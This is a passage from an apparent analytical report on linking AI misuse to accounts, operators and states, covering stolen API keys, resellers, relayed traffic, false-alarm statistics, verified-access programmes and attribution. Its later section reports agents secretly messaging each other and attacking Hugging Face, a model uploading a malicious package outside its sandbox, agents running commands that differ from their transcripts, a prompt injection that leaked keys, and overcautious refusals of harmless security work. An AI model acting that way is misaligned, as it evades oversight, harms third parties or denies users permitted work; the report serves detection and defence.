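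Work moving between accounts can be evidence that one operator controls them. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspected group of accounts during randomly chosen periods and checking whether other accounts become busier in those periods. Because the periods are random, an operator can't arrange for the pattern to look like coincidence. In simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged legitimate teams with backup accounts 82 to 98% of the time. It also took twelve weekly periods, which might be acceptable for a distillation campaign but is far too slow for an intruder who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours.

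## Stolen keys, resellers and relayed traffic

Account linking assumes that whoever controls an account is responsible for what happens on it. This assumption can fail when an intruder uses a customer's stolen key, because the log then records both people's requests under the customer's name. It can also fail when an account holder resells access or relays requests from another service, since the account may then carry requests from many strangers.

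| Arrangement | Account details describe | Network address leads to | Prompts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The victim | The victim, and the intruder or a proxy | The victim and the intruder |
| Reseller | The reseller, often under false names | The reseller's server | The reseller's customers |
| Another AI company's relay | Invented customers of a proxy service | The proxy service | The AI company's customers |

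In all three cases, the prompts are the best remaining evidence about the person doing the work, although they rarely include a name.

### What a thief gains

According to Anthropic, someone who steals a key can sell it, run agents at the owner's expense, and let suspicion fall on the owner. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for unauthorised use, and an organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud.

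GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, ran a month-long campaign in spring 2026 entirely on stolen keys. They wrote a scanner that searched public containers (software packages shared online) for keys left inside by mistake. The scanner tested each key and added the working ones to the set in use. The hacktivist tracked 42 targets, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14.

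Rotating the keys hid the campaign among the owners' requests, but it may also have given the developer a way to detect it. If all the campaign's requests went through the same proxy, the same IP address would have appeared in the logs for several unrelated customers' keys. A consultancy that maintains software for several clients would produce the same pattern, so the developer would still have to examine the work being done with the keys.

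The ShinyHunters affiliates, tracked as GTG-50014, found AI keys while breaking into companies and switched to using them for their own work. In the three weeks they used one stolen key, they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit. The operator frkoo also kept building a shop for stolen payment card records.

GTG-50020 planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation system that made it reveal its keys for several model providers. The attacker's software automatically switched to those keys and continued attacking the vendor. A switch like this could help an investigator who already knows the attacker's first account, because the same target list or unfinished task may reappear under a stolen key.

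Thieves also have a large supply of stolen logins. Kirk's team at Okta, a company that sells login software, analysed data posted on a Telegram channel on 2 August 2026. Infostealers, programs that copy saved credentials, had taken it from 5,871 machines in 162 countries. The team found dozens of valid API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens for technology and AI companies. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the password and the second login check. But many of the tokens were general logins for companies such as Google and Microsoft, so the sample doesn't show how many AI accounts criminals were using.

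### Comparing a key with its own past

Banks look for stolen cards by comparing each payment with the cardholder's earlier ones. A purchase in Lyon is suspicious if the same card was used in Toronto an hour earlier. The same method should work well for stolen keys, because software tends to call a model in a more regular pattern than a person shops.

Suppose a freight company in Hamburg has used one key for a year to process invoices. The requests come from a data centre in Frankfurt, and the agent can open documents, look up orders and send emails. One week, requests with the same key also start arriving from another country. They come from an agent with a command line and a network scanner, and its tasks involve testing login pages. The probabilities in this table are invented.

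| Change within a week | Chance if a thief has the key | Chance otherwise | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New location | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 |
| New tools | 0.7 | 0.01 | 70 |
| New kind of task | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 126,000. If thieves are using one key in 10,000, the odds of theft are about 12.6 to 1, or 93%.

This calculation wrongly treats the three changes as independent. A legitimate new project often causes all three at once. If one honest customer in 2,000 starts such a project in a given week, the chance of seeing all three changes without a theft is 0.0005, not the 0.000004 obtained by multiplication. The combined ratio then falls to about 1,000, and the probability of theft to 9%.

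For example, the freight company might have hired a foreign security firm to test its website and lent the firm its key. The location, tools and tasks would all change on the same day, as they would after a theft. The target is a better clue, since the security firm would be testing the freight company's own login pages. If half of thieves but only 1% of honest new projects test an unrelated company's login pages, seeing such a test raises the probability of theft from 9% to 83%.

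Another possible clue is a tiny request from an unfamiliar address shortly before the new work begins. Criminal vendors advertise "checkers" that test whether stolen tokens still work, and GTG-50029's scanner also tested keys. But programmers also send such test requests when they start a project.

The simplest check is to ask the customer's registered contact whether the new work is theirs, as a bank might message a cardholder about an unusual payment. This is quick and should settle most cases, unless the intruder also controls the contact's email.

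Comparing a key's activity with its past use is less useful if the key was stolen soon after it was created. It also works poorly for a large company that uses one key for hundreds of projects, because almost any new activity will resemble something in its history.

### Accounts with hundreds of users

A reseller's account has no single owner whose habits could serve as a baseline. Okta investigated Poison Claude, a service that sells access to Claude at 5 to 15% of the official price. Its operators say they collect accounts with promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon has offered new cloud customers, and route each request through one of them. Customers pay in cryptocurrency and change a setting so that Claude Code sends its requests to the reseller. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

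Such a service helps hide an attacker's identity. The developer sees the reseller's account and only the reseller's server, unless the reseller forwards the customer's address. If the requests run through Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't see their content either.

Pooling also disrupts detectors that keep a history for each user ID. Magnet's inventory, for instance, would combine the components that many honest programmers had obtained, and Magnet might flag those programmers as one attacker.

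A developer could partly solve this by tracking conversations instead of accounts. Scaffolds usually resend a session's history with each request, so consecutive requests share a long stretch of text even if they arrive through different accounts. The developer could match that text to reassemble the session, but couldn't tell which sessions belong to the same person unless that person reused something distinctive, such as a target list.

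An investigator who obtained a reseller's records could connect a session to a customer, which isn't possible from the developer's logs. A reseller that relays prompts can read all of them, and it may also know its customers' addresses and payments. Okta warns buyers that resellers may leak or sell this data.

Some resellers don't provide the model they advertise. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports a test by CISPA, a German research centre, in which a proxy's "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions, while the real model scored about 84% through Google's API. When a reseller substitutes another model, its customers' requests don't appear in the logs of the developer whose model it advertised.

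GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers. Anthropic might therefore see no sign of a customer's dealings with GTG-50021 until someone else began using that customer's account.

Replacing a stolen key doesn't necessarily end the theft. In a similar scheme that Anthropic describes, malware stayed on the victim's machine and sent the attacker each new session after the victim reset the old one. A developer that sees unfamiliar activity return soon after a reset should suspect that the owner's computer is compromised as well as the key.

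### Requests relayed from Kimi and DeepSeek

The middleman can also be another AI company. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded some requests for its Kimi models to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges, which it used to train its own models. The ten-day relay that Anthropic measured involved 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

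Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek's software checked incoming requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, tagged the people using them, and sent selected users' requests to Claude Opus.

A Kimi customer dealt with Moonshot, which sent the request through a proxy service's fraudulent account, so the end user was two steps removed from the account in Anthropic's records. Some people reached the Chinese companies through a model-routing service, which added a third step.

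Anthropic believes one relayed request probably came from a user affiliated with China's military. The user, who thought they were using Kimi, supplied surveillance camera data from Chengdu and asked whether a tracked person was behaving abnormally. The account details were fraudulent and very unlikely to identify the user, so Anthropic presumably based its assessment on the content, which included data from cameras outside military facilities.

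Moonshot and the proxy service got around Anthropic's restrictions. It would be misleading to attribute that to the user, who had no apparent intention of using Claude. Banning the account would do little to stop the surveillance, since Moonshot could answer the user's next request with Kimi.

Xiaomi's traffic could mislead an investigator about time as well as identity. Anthropic found that Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with Xiaomi's own models and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data, and it found no sign that the customers received Claude's answers. The log would therefore show when Xiaomi replayed a session, so an investigator couldn't use those times to infer the customer's working hours. A replayed session that contained a break-in could also look like a new attack.

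Reporters have recorded no substantive public reply from Moonshot or DeepSeek. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to the Taiwanese article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Stan (2026) wrote on 22 September, in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, that neither company had commented publicly.

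The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. According to Stan, officials had questioned staff at both but not decided on a penalty. The investigation suggests the regulator takes the allegations seriously, but it doesn't confirm them. Anthropic competes with both companies, and its logs are the main evidence.

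### The correspondent-banking comparison

Banks have a similar problem with customers they can't see. A small bank that can't make payments directly in a foreign currency may open an account with a larger bank, called a correspondent, which makes them on its behalf. The correspondent moves money for the small bank's customers, whom it has never met.

A correspondent generally examines the small bank's business and controls rather than investigating each of those people. It checks whether the payments fit that business and asks about the ones that don't. If the answers are poor, it can close the account. Correspondents also watch for nesting, in which the small bank lets other banks use its account, which puts the original customers another step away from the correspondent. Moonshot's use of a proxy service was a similar arrangement.

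A model developer could treat a company that builds a homework app in much the same way. It could ask how the company checks its users and require every request to include a random-looking identifier for the user who sent it. If one student asked for malware, the developer could tell the company which user to investigate without learning the student's name or cutting off the whole app.

AI developers are better placed than banks to notice harm, because a prompt often shows the purpose of a request in detail, while a bank transfer contains little about the purpose of the payment. But developers are worse placed to find out who is responsible, because a prompt has no name attached, while a transfer usually includes the names of the payer and the recipient.

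All of this depends on the middleman admitting that it is a middleman. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a proxy service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. Questioning the registered company would not have revealed who was behind the service.

A developer therefore has to find hidden middlemen before it can question them. An account with unrelated projects in a dozen languages might belong to a reseller, although a large software consultancy's account could look similar. Variety is also hard to measure when each account sends only a few requests a day, as in Moonshot's relay, so the developer would first have to group the accounts by other traits.

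Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find proxy accounts, and it can require identity checks when it suspects resale. It tries to trace the accounts to an organisation so that it can act against the whole network. Even then, it may not be able to reach the people behind the requests, and a reseller's customers can buy access from another reseller.

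## False alarms and what fraud detection teaches about them

Every method described so far sometimes flags honest customers. Because honest customers vastly outnumber attackers, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-positive rate is low, as in the earlier example of 100,000 accounts. A short formula does this calculation for any detector and shows how far today's detectors are from being reliable enough for a developer to act on their flags alone.

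### Precision from the base rate

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share r × b of all accounts and wrongly flags a share f × (1 − b). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is an application of Bayes' rule, and it is often easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flag is correct = b/(1 − b) × r/f

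A flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by r/f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. With recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, that factor is 90. In the earlier example, one account in a thousand was malicious, so the odds were 1 to 999 before the flag and about 1 to 11 after it.

Axelsson (2000) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a small office network that produced a million log entries a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering its recall to 70% would only reduce that share to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in intrusion detection, because recall can't rise above 100%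 but a false-positive rate can easily be a thousand times too high.

Magnet, the system that keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained, falls far short of that standard. Its false-positive rate was estimated earlier at 3.6%, or 6 false alarms in 168 harmless scenarios. That estimate assumes that exactly half the test set was harmful. Isak and Dressman call the set balanced but don't report the split. At that rate, a flag would multiply the odds that a user is malicious by 21. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, about one flag in 480 would be correct.

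A rate based on six false alarms is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 7.6%, so the share of flags that are correct could be anywhere from one in 220 to one in 1,000. For half of Magnet's flags to be correct at this base rate, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 13,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a developer would have to run the system on about 40,000 harmless users without any false alarms.

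The choice of harmless cases matters as well as their number. Magnet's harmless cases included failed attacks. Alfano and colleagues also used difficult cases when they set the Iris probe to flag at most 5% of harmless traces. At that setting, it flagged only 0.56% of harmless coding sessions. Suppose the probe catches 94% of harmful sessions, and one session in 10,000 is harmful. About one flag in 530 would be correct if the probe flagged 5% of harmless sessions, and about one in 60 if it flagged 0.56%. Neither rate is good enough for automatic bans, but the lower one would save reviewers a lot of work.

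### Adding a second signal

A developer can improve precision by requiring a second signal before it acts. If the two signals are independent, their ratios multiply.

Suppose a developer has a million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and runs Magnet on all of them. The developer then checks the flagged users for a second sign, such as scanning the servers of many unrelated companies. Suppose also that 80% of malicious users and 0.5% of harmless users show that sign.

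| Stage | Malicious users | Harmless users | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After Magnet | 75 | 35,711 | 0.2% |
| After an independent second signal | 60 | 179 | 25% |
| After a correlated second signal | 60 | 2,000 | 3% |

The second signal raises precision from about one correct flag in 480 to one in four, at the price of missing another 15 attackers.

In the last row, the same harmless users tend to trigger both signals. Penetration testers collect dual-use components, and they also scan many companies' servers. About 5,000 harmless users still trigger the second signal, but Magnet had already flagged 2,000 of them. Precision falls to 3%, although each signal measured alone is as accurate as before. The developer therefore has to measure the second signal on the first one's false alarms, where its false-positive rate is 5.6% rather than 0.5%.

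Two language models reading the same conversation are likely to make some of the same mistakes, since both react to the same words. Evidence from another part of the record is more likely to be independent. For instance, if a customer's registered contact replies that the work isn't theirs, that answer doesn't depend on how suspicious the prompts look.

### Review budgets and the cost of errors

Even at 25% precision, people have to check the flags, and they can check only a limited number. If staff could examine 500 accounts a week and picked them at random from Magnet's 35,786 flags, they would find about one attacker a week. They would do better to sort the accounts by score and work down from the top.

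The right measure is then precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked accounts that are malicious. If 20 of the top 500 are malicious, precision at 500 is 4%. A detector can have an excellent AUC and still have low precision at 500, because AUC depends on the order of the whole list and the staff review only the top 500 accounts.

Anthropic's risk score for banned accounts was designed for this kind of ranking. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, the six highest-risk accounts stayed in the same order. But the sample contained no innocent customers, so nobody knows whether the score would rank attackers above them.

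Ranking by probability alone can also waste the budget. A 2% chance that somebody has broken into a hospital's network probably deserves attention before a 30% chance that somebody is writing spam.

A developer can also set its threshold according to the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that an account is malicious, L the cost of missing an attacker, and W the cost of acting against a harmless account. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

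p > W / (W + L)

Suppose a missed attacker costs $50,000 and a review costs $50. A flagged account is then worth reviewing if the chance that it belongs to an attacker is above 0.1%. Even Magnet's flags, about 0.2% of which are correct, would meet that threshold, and staff would spend about $24,000 on reviews for each attacker they found. The threshold for suspending an account is much higher, at about 9%, if a wrongful suspension costs an honest company $5,000.

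These costs fall on different people, which is a serious weakness of the method. With the numbers above, if the developer suspended every account flagged by both independent signals, three-quarters of the people suspended would be innocent. They would bear most of W, but the developer sets its value. The $50 also leaves out the loss of privacy for about 480 people whose records staff would read to find one attacker.

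*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic expected many false positives with Claude Fable 5 and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A less capable model answered the blocked requests, so a false alarm disrupted a biologist's work less than a ban would have.

### Lessons from card fraud and money laundering

Card companies have dealt with rare crimes and limited staff for decades. In 2018, Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, working with an industrial partner, studied more than 75 million card transactions made over three years. They argued that most published fraud detectors relied on unrealistic assumptions about when transactions are correctly labeled as fraudulent or genuine. In practice, investigators check a small number of alerts promptly, and the remaining labels arrive much later, mostly when customers dispute payments.

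They trained one model on the investigators' recent decisions and another on the older, delayed labels, then combined the scores. This worked better than training a single model on everything. The investigators' cases are recent but unusual, because the detector had already flagged them as suspicious, and in a single model a large pool of ordinary transactions would swamp them.

An AI developer's labels are less reliable than a card issuer's. A cardholder can see a strange payment on a statement and complain, but a company that suffers a break-in usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one. If a developer labels every account without a complaint as harmless, it will train its detector to classify activity like that of the attackers it missed as harmless too.

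The labels that do exist come from investigations. A detector trained on Anthropic's 832 banned accounts, for example, would find more accounts like them, and those would become the next year's training data, so the data might never include an unfamiliar kind of attack.

Reviewing random accounts would break the loop, but slowly. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, staff would have to review about 100,000 accounts to find ten attackers. It's more efficient to sample where missed attackers are likely to be. Suppose 50,000 accounts score just below the threshold and staff review a random 500 of them. If three turn out to be malicious, the best estimate is that about 300 of the 50,000 are. An estimate based on three cases is rough, but without the sample the developer would have no estimate of how many attackers are in that group.

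Rarity also makes some common measures useless. At this base rate, a detector that never flags anybody is 99.99% accurate.

Detectors also become less accurate as behaviour changes. The bitcoin classifiers that failed after a dark market closed are one example. Honest customers' behaviour changes too, as more of them run many agents at once.

A detector's precision can rise simply because a larger share of users are malicious. Alfano and colleagues mention a general increase in cyberattacks in October 2026, a period now known as Black October. If such a wave tripled the share of malicious users from one to three in 10,000, Magnet's precision would rise from one correct flag in 480 to one in 160 without any improvement in the system. Staff who judged detectors only by their precision might wrongly credit a recent software update.

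People who receive too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and large ships. In his reading, most operators completely lose faith in an alarm by the time half of its alerts are false. If the same is true of misuse investigators, they would have trouble taking even the two-signal system above seriously. One remedy is to send them fewer cases and attach more evidence to each, such as the components in an inventory or the messages that triggered a probe.

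Banks tolerate much lower precision. People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of money-laundering alerts are false. The best figures for such a claim may come from a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group. The 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts.

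These figures are roughly consistent with the claim, but they don't measure false alarms. An analyst who closes an alert may have missed a crime, a report isn't proof of one, and a single report can cover several alerts. A closed alert takes some of a bank analyst's time, and the customer usually never learns of it. If an AI developer blocked requests or closed accounts based on alerts with the same precision, it would do far more damage.

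### Who gets flagged by mistake

False alarms most often affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. If each harmless cybersecurity request independently carried the Iris probe's 5.7% risk of a false alarm, a researcher who made 20 of them would have a 69% chance of at least one. An average false-alarm rate across all customers would hide this, because most of them never ask about security.

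OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) includes a warning that the company's monitors might affect security professionals while it adjusted them.

Security researchers complained when Anthropic released Fable in June 2026. One said that the model rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). These complaints don't show how often the model refused requests, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea. It reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions. Ordinary customers ask much easier questions, so they would probably get fewer refusals.

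Even people whose work only touches on security can look suspicious. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter described losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of applicants for jobs in offensive security. According to the recruiter, OpenAI rejected the appeal with a form reply. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this story, but a résumé full of intrusion techniques could mislead a classifier.

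A false alarm can also affect people who never sent the suspicious request. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its more cyber-capable models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. If a customer attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the suspected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. A customer can ask support to restore access before the seven-day restriction ends, but a week without a model could be expensive for a company whose product depends on it.

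### Verified access

Verified-access programmes try to reduce these errors with evidence about the customer. Approved customers should have a lower base rate of malicious use, so the developer can require stronger evidence before blocking them. A business registration or professional certificate is also a fairly independent signal, because it doesn't depend on the wording of a prompt.

Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers:

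| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

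An individual needs government identification and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

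Even after approval, extortion and denial-of-service attacks remain forbidden in all tiers, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. Security firms need separate approval before they use the programme for clients. Anthropic also requires data retention by default, which could be awkward for testers who have promised their clients confidentiality.

OpenAI launched its own programme in February 2026. By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic was then giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. OpenAI now offers two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced security assessments. Both have looser safeguards, which an approved customer has to turn on.

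Independent testers get the least from either programme. Neither company takes individual applications for the tier that covers penetration testing. Individuals can join Daybreak Blue, but joining does not by itself lift the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI's newest models. A freelancer may pass an identity check and still get the same refusals. Approval can also be short-lived. In another forum post, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reported losing verified status after one day, with no explanation.

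Verification is imperfect evidence of honesty. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have collected bug bounties from extortion victims might have passed a check of professional history, and bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic asks internal red teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it doesn't list each test's scope document as required evidence, so a verified tester could still attack a company that hadn't agreed to be tested.

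A verified account is also more valuable to a thief. Anthropic therefore requires customers who use API keys for Defense Access to replace them at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys for that tier. This would have hindered the ShinyHunters affiliates, who used one stolen key for about three weeks.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Most public data on mistakes comes from appeals. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. The table adds figures from its January 2026 and August 2025 editions and from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

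| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

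Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. These counts are consistent with Anthropic's detectors becoming less precise, its reviewers becoming more generous, or a single faulty rule banning thousands of people at once.

The error rate for the 2026 bans would be 0.37% only if the reviewers were always right and everybody who didn't appeal deserved the ban. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, the rate would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate could also lie outside this range, because an innocent customer may open an account with another company instead of appealing, and a persuasive attacker may win an appeal.

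The bans also cover much more than agents and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service and account creation from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban. The totals therefore count a person wrongly banned over location the same as a penetration tester wrongly banned for hacking. They leave out blocked requests, which are probably a more common problem for researchers than bans, and they don't include the attackers Anthropic missed. Readers also can't calculate a false-positive rate from them, because Anthropic doesn't state how many harmless accounts it left alone.

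For the same six months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of government requests and child-safety reports but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* refers readers to separate spreadsheets for complaint figures, which cover only the European Union.

European law also requires platforms to report on the accuracy of automated moderation. In its 2024 report, OpenAI said that human reviewers typically confirm the violations behind account terminations and that people review appeals. Its main figure on accuracy was a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test. That is evidence of progress, but readers can't tell from it how many innocent users OpenAI flagged.

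*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of 165 million contested moderation decisions. Anthropic reversed its decision in 10.6% of appeals. Many of the platforms' decisions concerned individual posts or their visibility, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes.

A random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, would give a better estimate. If independent reviewers examined 1,000 bans and found 50 to be wrong, the error rate would be 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The developer could publish separate figures for cyber misuse without naming anybody.

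The reviewers would need to see the conversations and the evidence behind each ban, and companies are reluctant to share these. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews social media platforms' decisions when users dispute them, describes this problem in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the vast majority of its account suspension cases, the platforms could not or would not provide the content it needed to judge whether the suspension was right.

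## How to move from an account to a person or a state

A correct flag establishes only that something harmful happened under an account. Before trying to identify the account holder, an investigator has to work out what caused the activity. The account holder or an intruder with a stolen key may have asked for it. A third party may have steered the agent through prompt injection, or the agent may have taken the harmful step without being asked.

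### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity exercises. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No person ordered the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concludes that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the exercise was scored.

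An investigator who saw only the pattern of work would probably have inferred that a human was in command. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. The group also developed rules for who owned a task and who could stop it.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. A penetration tester's agent could make the same mistake, and the log would record an unauthorised attack from an honest customer's account.

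Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models in these tests also ran without the usual safeguards. A person is therefore probably responsible for most attacks in customers' logs, but an investigator has to check.

### Finding the cause

An investigator can read backwards from the harmful action to the earliest request for it. If the request came in a user's message, the investigator can compare the session with the API key's past use to tell whether the account holder or a thief sent it. If the request first appears in a web page or an email that the agent read, the likely cause is an injected instruction. However, an attacker could plant the instruction in the tool results to pose as a victim, so the investigator should check whether the page existed and contained that text.

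An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of why it took an action nobody asked for. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later decided that the models' own statements didn't justify such a strong claim. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. When Anthropic showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

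A better test is for the developer to rerun the session from a saved point with one piece of text changed, and count how often the model takes the same action. At one point in the Mythos 5 incident, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of runs either way, so a sincere belief in the simulation doesn't seem to explain what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to continue when given clues that the attack was unauthorised.

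The same test could show whether an injected instruction or something else caused an agent's action. Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction and then emails a company's customer list to a stranger. If the agent sends the list in 80 of 100 reruns with the instruction and in one of 100 without it, the instruction was almost certainly the cause. Ordinary forensics has no equivalent test, because investigators can't rerun a human intruder's actions under different conditions.

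A rerun requires a saved transcript and the same version of the model. Simulated tool results may be unrealistic, and harmful steps left earlier in the transcript can push the model to continue. More importantly, a rerun tests only the model, so it can't show whether a user who typed an ambiguous request meant harm.

Even an exact copy of what the model wrote may not show what actually ran. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had worked out how to run a different command from the one in their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such substitutions, all small in scale.

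### Account, operator, organisation and sponsor

If a person did direct the work, the investigator can try to attribute it at four levels.

| Level | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Whose registration or key carried the requests? | Sign-up, payment and key records |
| Operator | Who directed the agents? | Prompts, reused aliases, personal details |
| Organisation | Whom does the operator work for? | Internal documents, employment records, shared servers |
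| Sponsor | Who ordered or paid for the work? | Contracts, payments, intelligence from outside the log |

Each step in attribution needs its own evidence. One of the undergraduates in GTG-10007 had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Those facts are good leads, but they don't show that either company, or the Chinese government, ordered the group's attacks.

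Doubt also accumulates with each step. If an investigator is 80% sure of each of the three steps from account to sponsor, assuming that the earlier steps are right, the whole chain has about a 51% chance of being correct.

Rid and Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that attribution is a matter of degree rather than simply solved or unsolved. They divide the work into three layers. Technical analysts establish how the attack worked, operational analysts reconstruct its design and the attacker's profile, and strategic analysts judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next. A log can show how an intruder got in, but an analyst has to infer the motive by comparing hypotheses.

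Rid and Buchanan describe how Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, traced an intruder who used the name "cpyy" to a Chinese army unit. Registration records linked the name to a man called Chen Ping. Hartley then found Chen's online photo album, where a folder named "office" contained pictures of military hats and identifiable buildings. The buildings matched the unit's Shanghai headquarters. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agree, though they report that the security companies FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas.

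Rid and Buchanan use "aperture" to mean the range of sources an investigator can draw on. After intruders broke into American defence networks in the late 1990s, US officials combined forensic data with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspect buildings, and attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI developer has few such sources. It can often be confident in identifying an account or an operator, but should usually be more cautious about naming a sponsor.

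### The Diamond Model

Investigators also need a way to record what they know about each part of an attack. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, describe every step of an intrusion as an event in which an adversary uses a capability, over some infrastructure, against a victim. In simplified form, an event is

E = ⟨(adversary, c₁), (capability, c₂), (infrastructure, c₃), (victim, c₄)⟩

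where each c is the analyst's confidence in that entry. Separate values help to prevent strong evidence about the victim from making a guess about the adversary look strong too. The adversary entry usually starts empty, and analysts work towards it from the others. For example, they might take a server's address from one session, search for other sessions that contacted the server, and find more victims or an alias.

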